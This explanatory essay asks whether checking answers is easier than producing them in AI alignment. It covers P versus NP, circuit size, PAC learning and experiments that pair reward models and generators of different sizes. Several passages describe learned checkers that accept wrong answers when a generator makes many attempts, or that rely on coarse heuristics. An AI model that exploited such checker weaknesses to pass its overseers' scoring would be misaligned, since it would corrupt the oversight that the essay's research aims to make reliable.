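# Easy to check and easy to learn to check: two different claims about verification in AI alignment

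## What are the two claims that checking is easier than producing?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which would let people or trained networks supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers often support this idea by citing P versus NP, an open problem in theoretical computer science. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, did so in his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that "most computer scientists believe that NP != P" and concluded that evaluation is formally easier than generation for a large class of problems.

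Leike offered this in defence of a plan in which people, with the help of AI assistants, score the work of a stronger system and use the scores to train it. The sentence leaves unclear what "easier" means. It could mean that checking an answer takes less computing time than producing one, which is the subject of P versus NP. It could also mean that a network can learn to check from fewer examples, or at a smaller size, than it would need to learn to produce. Training an overseer requires something like the second meaning to be true. The ambiguity predates the essay. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that "easier" might refer to labour, effort or the number of insights required, or to something like the formal notions of complexity theory. They listed separately the assumption that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately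 enough. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, still cite the computational argument as part of the motivation for training language models on each other's answers.

### Checking a tour

Suppose a map has 20 cities, and direct roads join only some pairs of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along these roads that visits each city exactly once. To check a proposed cycle, given as a list of 20 city names, a program confirms that no name repeats and then looks up 20 roads, one for each leg, including the one from the last city back to the first. If all 20 roads exist, the list is a Hamiltonian cycle.

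Finding a tour without a proposal takes more work. Every tour can start from the same city, which leaves 19! orders for the others. Each tour appears twice among them because one can drive it in either direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, candidates. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need almost two years. With 40 cities, the check takes 40 look-ups, and there are about 10^46 candidates.

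The problem is easier than the number of candidates suggests, since nobody has to try them one by one. A method from the 1960s builds tours out of shorter paths. For each set of cities and each end point, it records in a table whether some path visits exactly those cities and ends at that point. For 20 cities this takes about five million entries, which a laptop can handle. But the table more than doubles with every added city, and at 60 cities it would need over 10^19 entries.

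Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, called certificates, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the question "does this map have a Hamiltonian cycle?", the certificate is the tour. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as everyday cases of the same kind. In a discussion of language-model tasks, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that checking can be efficient given the certificate even when finding the answer from the problem alone is hard.

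Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. No one knows whether NP contains any other problems. In *The Importance of the P versus NP Question*, Cook asks whether a deterministic Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can accept in polynomial time everything that a nondeterministic one, which can guess, accepts in polynomial time. This is equivalent to the question about certificates, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a certificate and then check it.

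These definitions concern yes-or-no questions, but a generator has to produce the tour itself, which is a search problem. For Hamiltonian cycles the difference matters little. Given a fast method for the yes-or-no question, one can find a tour by deleting the roads one at a time, asking after each deletion whether a tour still exists, and putting the road back if the answer is no. A map of 20 cities has at most 190 roads, so after at most 190 questions only the tour remains. Hamiltonian cycle is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a tour on every map that has one.

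Certificates in NP support only "yes" answers. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every map with no tour, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. Software has a similar asymmetry. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gave the example of an assistant that points to a bug, the input that triggers it and the line at fault. A programmer can confirm such a report much more easily than find the bug alone. The report certifies that the code has a fault, but in general no equally short report can certify that the code has none. Leike and colleagues also acknowledged that evaluating a bare yes-or-no answer need not be any easier than producing it. They argued that evaluation becomes easier than answering once the user also asks for an explanation, which is true where a short and checkable explanation exists.

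### What P ≠ NP would and would not establish

P ≠ NP is a conjecture that most specialists believe, and the one-million-dollar prize for settling it remains unclaimed. The nearest thing to progress came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a related conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. That conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP. The new result does not settle P versus NP, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. Anthropic's documentation stated that software had checked its proof but no human mathematician had.

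Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show how much harder solving is than checking. It would show that the time to solve some problems grows faster than every polynomial, but that growth could still be much slower than exponential. Many researchers used to assume a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed to have refuted it. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so P versus NP stays open. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review. If the claim holds up, solving these problems will still look harder than checking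 their solutions, but by less than most of the field had assumed.

The conjecture is also about the worst inputs, as inputs grow without limit. A problem outside P may be easy on most cases that arise in practice. For example, simple methods usually find a tour quickly on random maps with plenty of roads. P ≠ NP has no consequences for any fixed size, such as 20 cities, because a finite table could in principle hold every answer.

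A problem belongs to NP only if a fast checker for its certificates exists, so P ≠ NP means that some problems with a fast checker have no fast solver. The conjecture has no bearing on whether there is a fast checker for judging a research plan or a legal argument.

A person wrote the tour checker without using any data. A programmer who knows what a tour is can write it in a dozen lines, and it is correct on every map and every list. It is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete, meaning that it accepts every right one. The definition of NP does not involve learning either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem*, a statement for general readers, describes the difference between solving and checking only in terms of time: generating a solution often takes far longer than verifying one.

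### Learning a checker from examples

For many tasks, nobody can write an exact checker. No programmer has an exact rule for whether a summary is faithful to its source, for example, so developers train a network to judge, using labelled examples. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each example contains a task, a model's candidate answer, and a label that is 1 if the answer matches a reference solution and 0 if it doesn't. For tours, the network would receive maps, lists of cities and labels, and would have to work out the rule from these.

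The standard theory of this situation is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner picks a function from a hypothesis class H, such as all the functions that a network of a given design can compute with different weights. The examples come independently from a fixed distribution D over problems and candidate answers. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. The learner meets the PAC standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to the error ε, and "probably" refers to the failure probability δ, which allows for an unrepresentative set of examples. Sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to meet this standard for given ε and δ, whatever D is.

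A short calculation shows what this number depends on. Suppose that H is finite and contains a perfect checker, and that the learner returns any hypothesis that fits all m examples. A bad hypothesis, with error above ε, fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This drops to δ or less once

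m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any member of H, then |H| is at most 2^1000, and about 70,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% probability. The formula depends on the number of hypotheses but not on how long each takes to run, so a class of slow checkers gets the same bound as an equally large class of fast ones. It also leaves out the work of finding a hypothesis that fits the data, which can be enormous. Valiant's own definition required the learner to finish in polynomial time, but later authors often treat that requirement separately.

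When a network's weights can take any real value, H is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, then replaces ln |H|. It is the largest number d for which H can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. For example, straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line. Lines cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε if H contains a perfect checker, and as d/ε² if it does not.

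Capacity is the size of the network, or of the circuit of logic gates, needed to represent a function. It is a property of one function, whereas the VC dimension is a property of a whole class. A very small checker may belong to a very large class, and a learner that searches that class with no preference for small functions may need many examples to find that checker.

### The reward model

The usual learned checker in AI training is the reward model, a network that scores answers. Leike and colleagues proposed training the reward model on a user's feedback, then using its scores as rewards to train a second system, the generator, by reinforcement learning (trial and error).

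*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers commonly turn a language model into a reward model. They replace the final step, which turns the model's output into probabilities for the next piece of text, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The resulting network takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a score r. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which answer people preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which is a standard classification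 problem. For mathematical and other step-by-step reasoning, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), developers typically train the reward model to sort correct from incorrect reasoning, using labels for either the outcome or individual steps.

Leike's essay puts the human feedback used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, at about 50,000 comparisons, which Leike considered moderate. The figure shows that useful training is practical with that much data, but to show that checking took fewer examples than producing, we would also need to know how many examples it takes to train a generator to the same standard without a reward model.

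Standards for a good learned checker also differ. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which includes an experiment on checking Hamiltonian cycles, counts a reward model as a verifier only if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one by some margin. A PAC guarantee is much weaker, because it limits only the average error on answers from D. Suppose a learned checker wrongly accepts one in 100 of a generator's wrong answers. If the generator produces only wrong answers, makes 500 independent attempts and submits the first one that passes, it will submit a wrong answer more than 99% of the time, even though the checker's average error is still 1%. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) accordingly lists robustness under optimisation as a separate requirement, alongside soundness and efficiency. It asserts that only formal domains, such as proof checking,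 program execution and the rules of games, have checkers that meet all three.

### Five quantities

Swamy and colleagues lay out how one might argue from P ≠ NP to a claim about learning. Some problems would have a small circuit for checking solutions but no small circuit for generating them, so one would expect to learn the checker from fewer samples than the generator. They also raise doubts about the last step. The argument involves quantities measured in different units, such as circuit size and number of samples, which need not rise or fall together.

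| Quantity | Unit | Hand-written tour checker, 20 cities | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run the checker | Steps per answer | 20 road look-ups and a scan for repeated names | One pass of the network over prompt and answer |
| Size of the smallest checker | Logic gates or network weights | A small circuit | Unknown; developers usually start from the generator's own architecture |
| Examples needed to learn it | Labelled examples for a given ε and δ | None | Tens of thousands of comparisons in the case of InstructGPT |
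| Computation needed to train it | Total steps of training | None | Repeated weight updates over the whole data set |
| Error on answers selected to pass it | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Zero | Can far exceed the average error ε |

P versus NP concerns only the time to run the checker. The next sections take the other four quantities in turn.

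## Does a checker that runs fast fit in a smaller network than the generator?

P versus NP is about running time, but training a reward model also requires choosing its size. Swamy and colleagues outline an argument that connects time to size through circuits. They state that P ≠ NP means some problems have a polynomial-depth checker circuit but no polynomial-depth generator circuit. This claim needs two corrections, and even the corrected version describes the smallest networks that could exist, which may differ greatly from the ones that training produces.

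### Depth, size and P/poly

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. Its size is the total number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another even when all other work runs in parallel.

Depth cannot separate checkers from generators here, because every function of n bits has a circuit whose depth is only slightly more than n. For each input on which the function outputs 1, the circuit has a group of AND gates that outputs 1 only for that input, which takes about log₂ n levels of two-input gates. A tree of OR gates combines the results. There are at most 2^n such inputs, so the tree has at most n levels. A generator with many output bits needs one such circuit per bit, side by side. The depth stays polynomial in n, but the number of gates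 can exceed 2^n.

The 20-city maps from the previous section show that a circuit with little depth can still be very large. One circuit that decides whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle tests all 6 × 10^16 candidate tours at once. Its depth is only 61, with 5 levels to confirm the 20 roads of each tour and 56 to combine the answers, but it has more than 10^18 gates. A circuit that uses the table method from the 1960s has about 85 million gates, plus some more if it must also write out the tour. A circuit can check a proposed tour with about 25,000 gates.

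The claim should therefore be that some problems in NP have polynomial-size circuits for checking solutions but not for generating them. The part about checking is a theorem, since any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into polynomial-size circuits. P ≠ NP does not imply the part about generating, because a problem outside P could still have polynomial-size circuits. A problem in P must have a single polynomial-time algorithm for inputs of every length, whereas circuits can differ for each length, and there need not be a method for finding them.

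P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Equivalently, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve them if it also receives an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. P/poly contains all of P, as well as some problems that no algorithm can solve without advice. So even if P ≠ NP, a compact circuit might find tours on all maps of 1,000 cities, although no fast algorithm works for every number of cities.

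Ruling this out requires assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly. That assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse, so as far as anyone knows it is the stronger conjecture. Most complexity theorists believe both. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if P/poly contained NP, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level.

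P/poly also suits neural networks better than P does. A network's weights act like advice because developers use a great deal of computation to produce them once, during training, and then apply the same weights to every input. But the stronger conjecture, like P ≠ NP, is still about worst cases, so a small network that finds tours on most maps would not contradict it.

### What fits in one pass of a transformer

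Training may never find a small checker circuit, even if one exists. A network with billions of weights can represent very many functions that agree with the tour checker on all the training examples but differ from it elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the data and the training method. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that training large networks tends to produce simple functions. They also suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to measure the complexity of the circuits in reward models and generators. Such measurements would test the claim about size more directly than comparing parameter counts.

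Large networks are also limited in what they can represent. Current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the words in parallel. A longer input gets more total computation but no more sequential steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass of such a network can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, if the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can also take majority votes over any number of inputs.

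P contains TC⁰, and most theorists expect P to be much larger. A program can quickly work out what a given Boolean circuit outputs on a given input by going through the gates in order. But this task is P-complete, so if it were in TC⁰, everything in P would be. A check that involves following a long computation can therefore run fast on an ordinary computer and still, if the theorists are right, not fit into one pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

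The tour check does fit, because all 20 road look-ups can happen at the same time. A one-pass checker can sometimes check an answer that includes complete working when it couldn't check the bare answer. If the answer to the circuit task lists the output of every gate, for example, the checker only has to confirm that each output follows from that gate's inputs, and it can check all the gates in parallel. Every problem in NP has certificates that include the working in this way, although they are longer than the plain ones.

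A checker can also write out its own reasoning. Each new word takes another pass through the network, and that pass can use everything written so far. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with polynomially many such steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. A checker that reasons in writing can therefore, in principle, carry out any polynomial-time check, though it uses more computation per answer.

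A generator writes one word at a time, so one with 32 layers goes through 9,600 layers in sequence to produce a 300-word answer. A reward model made from the same network reads the whole answer and scores it in 32. So a checker and a generator with the same number of weights can do different amounts of sequential computation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, cite earlier experiments in which checkers that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict outperformed reward models that output only a score. They attribute the difference to better use of the model's ability to generate text. The extra sequential steps may also be part of the reason.

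### A small generator that no small checker can catch

For some tasks the generator is the smaller of the two, at least under a standard assumption in cryptography. One example comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which developers train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these samples from real ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn’t Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, found that even a generator of constant depth can probably produce samples that no discriminator of polynomial size can distinguish from real ones, without having learned the real distribution.

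In the simplest version, the real data are uniformly random strings of d bits. The generator stretches a shorter random string of m bits, called the seed, to d bits. Each output bit depends on only k seed bits, where k is a small constant. In a construction by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, the designer randomly picks k seed positions for each output bit, keeps them fixed, and applies the same rule to compute every output bit. The rule Chen and colleagues used in their experiments takes five seed bits, adds three of them to the product of the other two, and outputs 1 if the total is odd. This takes about 13 gates per output bit, and the circuit's depth doesn't grow with the length of the seed.

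Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and the output has 10,000. The generator then needs about 130,000 gates. It can produce at most 2^1,000 of the 2^10,000 possible strings, so a truly random string is among them with probability at most 2^−9,000. An ideal checker would label a string as generated if some seed produces it and as random otherwise, so it would almost never make a mistake.

Deciding whether some seed produces a given string is a problem in NP, with the seed as the certificate. Given the seed, a checker can rerun the generator and compare the two strings, which takes fewer than 200,000 gates. Without the seed, it has to search for one or find some statistical trace that the generator leaves. The cryptographic assumption is that no polynomial-size circuit can do either. More exactly, any such circuit accepts generated strings and random strings with probabilities that differ by a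 negligible amount, meaning one that eventually drops below 1/p(m) for every polynomial p.

Chen and colleagues had to carry this over from circuits to neural networks. Suppose some discriminator of polynomial size gives generated strings a noticeably different average score from random ones. If small changes in the input cannot change the score too much, the scores cluster around their averages, so the two kinds of string exceed some cut-off with noticeably different probabilities. The network and the cut-off can together be converted into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, which would violate the assumption. The researchers extended the result to generators that start from Gaussian noise and produce continuous outputs. They also trained a discriminator on Goldreich's construction, and it could not tell the generated strings from random ones.

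The example counts against the argument from P ≠ NP. If P/poly contained NP, some polynomial-size circuit would answer the question about seeds, and the cryptographic assumption would be false. The assumption therefore implies the corrected premise about circuits, that P/poly does not contain NP. But it also implies that some task has a tiny generator and no polynomial-size checker. Unless cryptographers are wrong about generators of this kind, the premise does not imply that checkers are smaller than generators in general.

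This is consistent with the definition of NP, which requires a fast check only when the checker has the certificate. A GAN discriminator receives the generator's output but not the seed that produced it. A reward model may be in a similar position if the answer it scores omits the evidence needed to check it.

The example rests on an assumption, and Chen and colleagues explain why removing it would be hard. An unconditional proof that an explicit generator of this sort defeats even constant-depth discriminators only slightly larger than linear size would show that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. Whether the two classes differ has been an open question for decades. The generator's task is also easier than answering questions, because it may output any string that looks random. The closest practical parallel is telling genuine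 data from fake, rather than checking a solution to a problem someone else has set.

### Experiments that vary the two sizes separately

The theory leaves open how large a checker has to be on ordinary tasks, so researchers have studied this by pairing generators and checkers of different sizes. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3 models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps each. They trained a generator for two passes over the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final number was right. They then trained a second network, the checker, to predict these labels. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the checker scored highest. This improved results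 about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, which is roughly the ratio between their two main sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Cobbe and colleagues expected checkers to help partly because they considered verification simpler than generation. When they varied the sizes separately, a large generator with a small checker did significantly better than a small generator with a large checker. Their explanation was that the checker "may often be relying on relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one generator's solutions apart, instead of verifying them thoroughly, so the result might show only that this coarser kind of checking needs less capacity. Consistent with this, accuracy started to fall when the 6-billion-parameter checker chose from more than 400 solutions, and they suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that fool the checker.

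The comparison also favours the large generator for a reason unrelated to checking. If a large generator solves 50% of problems on a single attempt and a small one solves 20%, the small generator's checker has to add 30 percentage points just to match solutions picked at random from the large one. Keeping the generator fixed and changing only the checker would better measure how much capacity checking takes.

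In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) published the numbers for such a comparison. They trained generators and checkers with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and tested all nine pairs on GSM8K. For each problem, the generator wrote 48 candidate solutions as short Python programs, and the checker picked one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Generator | No checker | 125M checker | 350M checker | 1.3B checker |
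|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| 350M | 65.9 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.3B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

With the smallest generator, moving from the smallest to the largest checker added 7.2 points. Enlarging the generator by the same factor, without a checker, added 5.1 points. The smallest generator with the largest checker scored 76.1%, while the largest generator with the smallest checker scored 71.7%. Cobbe and colleagues found the reverse. Liu and colleagues wrote that the result "counters our intuition that verification is an easier task than generation".

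The generators and checkers had different training data, so this result doesn't cleanly show that checking needs the larger network. The generators learned from 12.3 million synthetic problems with solutions, while the checkers learned from sampled solutions to about 7,500 real problems. A larger checker starts from a better pretrained model, which may have made up for the smaller variety of problems. On SVAMP, a second set of arithmetic problems, the two mixed pairs scored closer together, at 74.1% and 72.2%.

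The checkers were also far from perfect. An earlier, weaker version of the 1.3-billion-parameter generator solved 94% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so a perfect checker should have reached about that level. The best learned checker reached 81.5%. Liu and colleagues also found that some of the scores a checker gave partway through a solution made little sense, even though its final verdict was correct. They suspected that the checker had learned patterns peculiar to its generator's programs.

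School arithmetic is a poor test of the argument from P ≠ NP, because a solution to a word problem has no separate certificate to check. To be sure the solution is right, a checker has to read the question, work out which operations it calls for and redo the sums, which is most of what the generator had to do.

Swamy and colleagues made the comparison for summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A generator wrote several summaries, a reward model chose the best, and GPT-4o judged the outcome. Reward models much smaller than the generator did almost as well as those of the same size, and much larger ones did not do noticeably better. The researchers took this as evidence that summaries are easier to check than to write.

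The result shows that size didn't limit the reward models, at least over this fivefold range, but it doesn't establish that generators need more capacity. That would require measuring how summary quality depends on the generator's size. The flat results may also have other causes. The sampling temperature, which controls how much a generator's outputs vary, was only 0.1, so the candidates were probably similar and even an excellent reward model would have had little to choose between. Inconsistent human preferences may also have limited all the reward models equally. And with 600 test prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about two percentage points.

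Two studies from 2025 cover a much wider range of sizes, but they used ordinary language models that had not been trained specifically as checkers. The researchers prompted these models to reason about a solution and then give a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 such models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. These included Sudoku and 3-SAT, for which exact checkers need at most a few thousand gates for puzzles of ordinary size. Averaged over the nine tasks, larger models gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer right answers, but they often accepted more wrong ones.

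Accuracy alone can hide the effect of such mistakes, so Lu and colleagues also measured what they call verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a generator is right half the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 25 percentage points. If a larger checker accepted 98% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the gain would fall to 21 points. In the study, models that were better at solving the problems gained more from checking answers by models from other families, but not from checking their own.

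Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, each as both generator and checker. Wrong answers from strong generators were harder to detect than wrong answers from weak ones. With GPT-4o as the checker, the difference in accuracy between a 9-billion-parameter generator and a 27-billion-parameter one from the same family shrank by 75.7%. But when the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was no more useful than a 7-billion-parameter checker, and neither helped much.

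An exact checker for tours has the same size regardless of which generator proposes the tour. The learned checkers in these experiments worked better or worse depending on which generator they were checking, so a reward model that is large enough for one generator may be too small for its successor.

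## Does a smaller checker need fewer training examples?

The last step in the argument that Swamy and colleagues outline is that a smaller checker needs fewer training examples. They base this step on uniform convergence, a family of results that limit how far the error on the training examples can differ from the true error, for every hypothesis in a class at once. The bound derived in the first section, m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε, is a simple, related result. It is lower for the checker than for the generator only if the learner picks the checker from a smaller class.

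### Counting checkers and generators

Suppose a learner knows the layout of a 100-cell maze, except for whether each of 20 doors is open or locked. A checker accepts a route if it reaches the exit without passing through a wall or a locked door, so the learner only has to learn which doors are locked. That leaves 2^20 candidate checkers, about a million. If a generator is a table that gives one of four directions for each cell, there are 4^100 = 2^200 candidate generators.

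Suppose we require an error of at most 5% with 99% probability, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For the checker, ln |H| is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Their sum divided by 0.05 gives about 370 examples, each a route labelled valid or invalid. For the generator, ln |H| is 138.6, so the bound is about 2,865 examples, each a cell labelled with the direction of the shortest way out, with a fixed rule for ties and dead ends.

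Both numbers are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the generator needs more data. If all 100 cells are equally likely, about 400 examples are enough for the generator, because with 99% probability they include at least 95 of the cells. A learner that memorises directions will be right on those. A 5% error rate also means that the checker misjudges one route in 20, but that the generator points the wrong way in one cell in 20. If the generator's mistakes were random, it would complete a 20-step route without error only 36% of the time.

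The bound does not depend on running time, so the difference between 370 and 2,865 examples comes entirely from the class sizes chosen, 2^20 and 2^200.

A limit on circuit size does limit the number of circuits in the class. One can describe a circuit by listing each gate's type and where its two inputs come from. For a tour checker with 25,000 gates, this takes about 31 bits per gate, or 770,000 bits, so there are at most 2^770,000 such circuits. The bound is then about 11 million labelled tours. For circuits with 85 million gates, enough for the table method of finding tours, it is more than 60 billion examples. The smaller circuit has the smaller bound only if someone restricts the learner to circuits of at most 25,000 gates.

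### Where the assumption comes from

Swamy and colleagues trace the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches skilled behaviour and tries to work out the reward function behind it. Here the reward function is the checker, and the policy, which chooses the actions, is the generator. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and gave three algorithms for it. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

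The Gradient illustrates the idea with a self-driving car. The learner uses recordings of human drivers to find how much weight the reward should give each of several features of the driving, then finds a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward with ten features takes ten numbers, far fewer than a table of what to do in every traffic situation.

The reward in this example is compact because someone chose a short list of features. Ng and Russell considered this case, where the reward is a weighted sum of given features, and also the case where the reward is a table with a separate number for each state. Such a table is no more compact than a table of actions. Ng and Russell also characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, so behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

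Swamy and colleagues say this argument implicitly assumes that the class of rewards is much smaller than the class of policies. They doubt that this holds for language models, whose developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy.

### What happens when the classes are equal

One of Swamy and colleagues' two reservations about the argument from uniform convergence is that such bounds often predict the behaviour of deep networks poorly. A network with 1.4 billion weights of 32 bits each belongs to a class of up to 2^(45 billion) functions, for which the formula gives a bound of over 600 billion examples. Swamy and colleagues trained reward models of this size on about 93,000 comparisons, and the models were good enough to improve a generator. The difference between two bounds this loose is a poor guide to the difference in how much data two models need.

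The other reservation is that the reward model and the policy usually share an architecture. There are then as many candidate checkers as candidate generators, so the bound on the number of training examples needed is the same for both.

Swamy and colleagues turned this second point into a theorem. A language model gives each next word a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's words gives the probability of the whole answer. The logarithm of that probability can serve as a score, so every policy is also a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model r to people's comparisons and then look for a policy with a high average reward. In the version they analyse, the policy is also rewarded for varied answers. The best such policy, called soft-optimal, gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r.

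Suppose a policy gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Used as a reward model, it scores them by their log probabilities, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The soft-optimal policy for these scores has probabilities proportional to e^(−0.51), e^(−1.20) and e^(−2.30), which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore leads back to the original policy.

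Theorem 2.2 of their paper applies this to training. If the reward models and the policies cover the same set of scoring functions, the two-stage method gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Both methods select the function in that set that makes the comparisons most probable, and the reinforcement learning stage then turns it back into the policy. The proof assumes that every optimisation is exact and that nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point, though a companion theorem covers the case where something does. The result holds for any number of comparisons, so under these conditions training a checker first does not reduce the number of comparisons needed. Information theory supports this conclusion, because a reward model contains no human judgements beyond those in its training data, and fitting it can only lose some of them.

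Theorem 3.1 covers a learner that considers only a subset of the reward models, such as the simple ones. Each reward in the subset has one soft-optimal policy, and these policies form a subset of policies. By the theorem, fitting a reward from the first subset and then applying reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting a policy directly from the second, if two conditions hold. The policy network must be able to represent the soft-optimal policy of the fitted reward, and the scores of the directly fitted policy must belong to the subset of rewards.

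Each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, so a million rewards produce at most a million policies. Likewise, each combination of locked doors in the maze has one table of shortest routes, so at most 2^20 of the 2^200 tables can be right. A learner that searched only those tables would have a bound of 370 examples, the same as the checker. The bound of 2,865 was larger because it included tables that no combination of doors could produce.

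The remaining work is to search those policies. In the maze this is easy, because a standard shortest-path method fills in the whole table once the doors are known. For tours, going from the checker to the generator means finding the tour. Swamy and colleagues explain that to choose the next word well, a generator needs, for each possible word, the logarithm of the sum of e^r over all the ways the answer could continue. Halfway through a tour, this value depends on how many of the possible continuations are valid. A checker never has to calculate it, because it is given only finished tours.

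They conclude that finding the policy for a given reward requires solving a hard reinforcement learning problem, and they know of no practical way to limit the search to these policies except training in two stages. If P ≠ NP matters here, it matters for the computation needed to turn a checker into a generator. The checker and the generator can need the same number of examples.

### Whether training favours simple checkers

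Swamy and colleagues propose that the two-stage method often works better in practice because training is biased towards some functions in a class. They cite evidence that the bias is towards simple functions, and findings that larger networks often do not need more data. If the right reward is simpler than its best policy, and simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, a reward model can learn the reward from modest data even though its class is as large as the policy's. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas direct training has to search all policies. A later section covers the experiments that test this hypothesis.

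A preference for simple functions can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, just as a small class can. Suppose a learner returns the function with the shortest description that fits its data, and the right checker has a description of 20 bits. Fewer than 2^21 descriptions are that short, so the learner is in effect choosing from fewer than 2^21 functions, however many the whole class contains. The bound is then about 385 examples, compared with about 2,880 for a generator whose shortest description is 200 bits.

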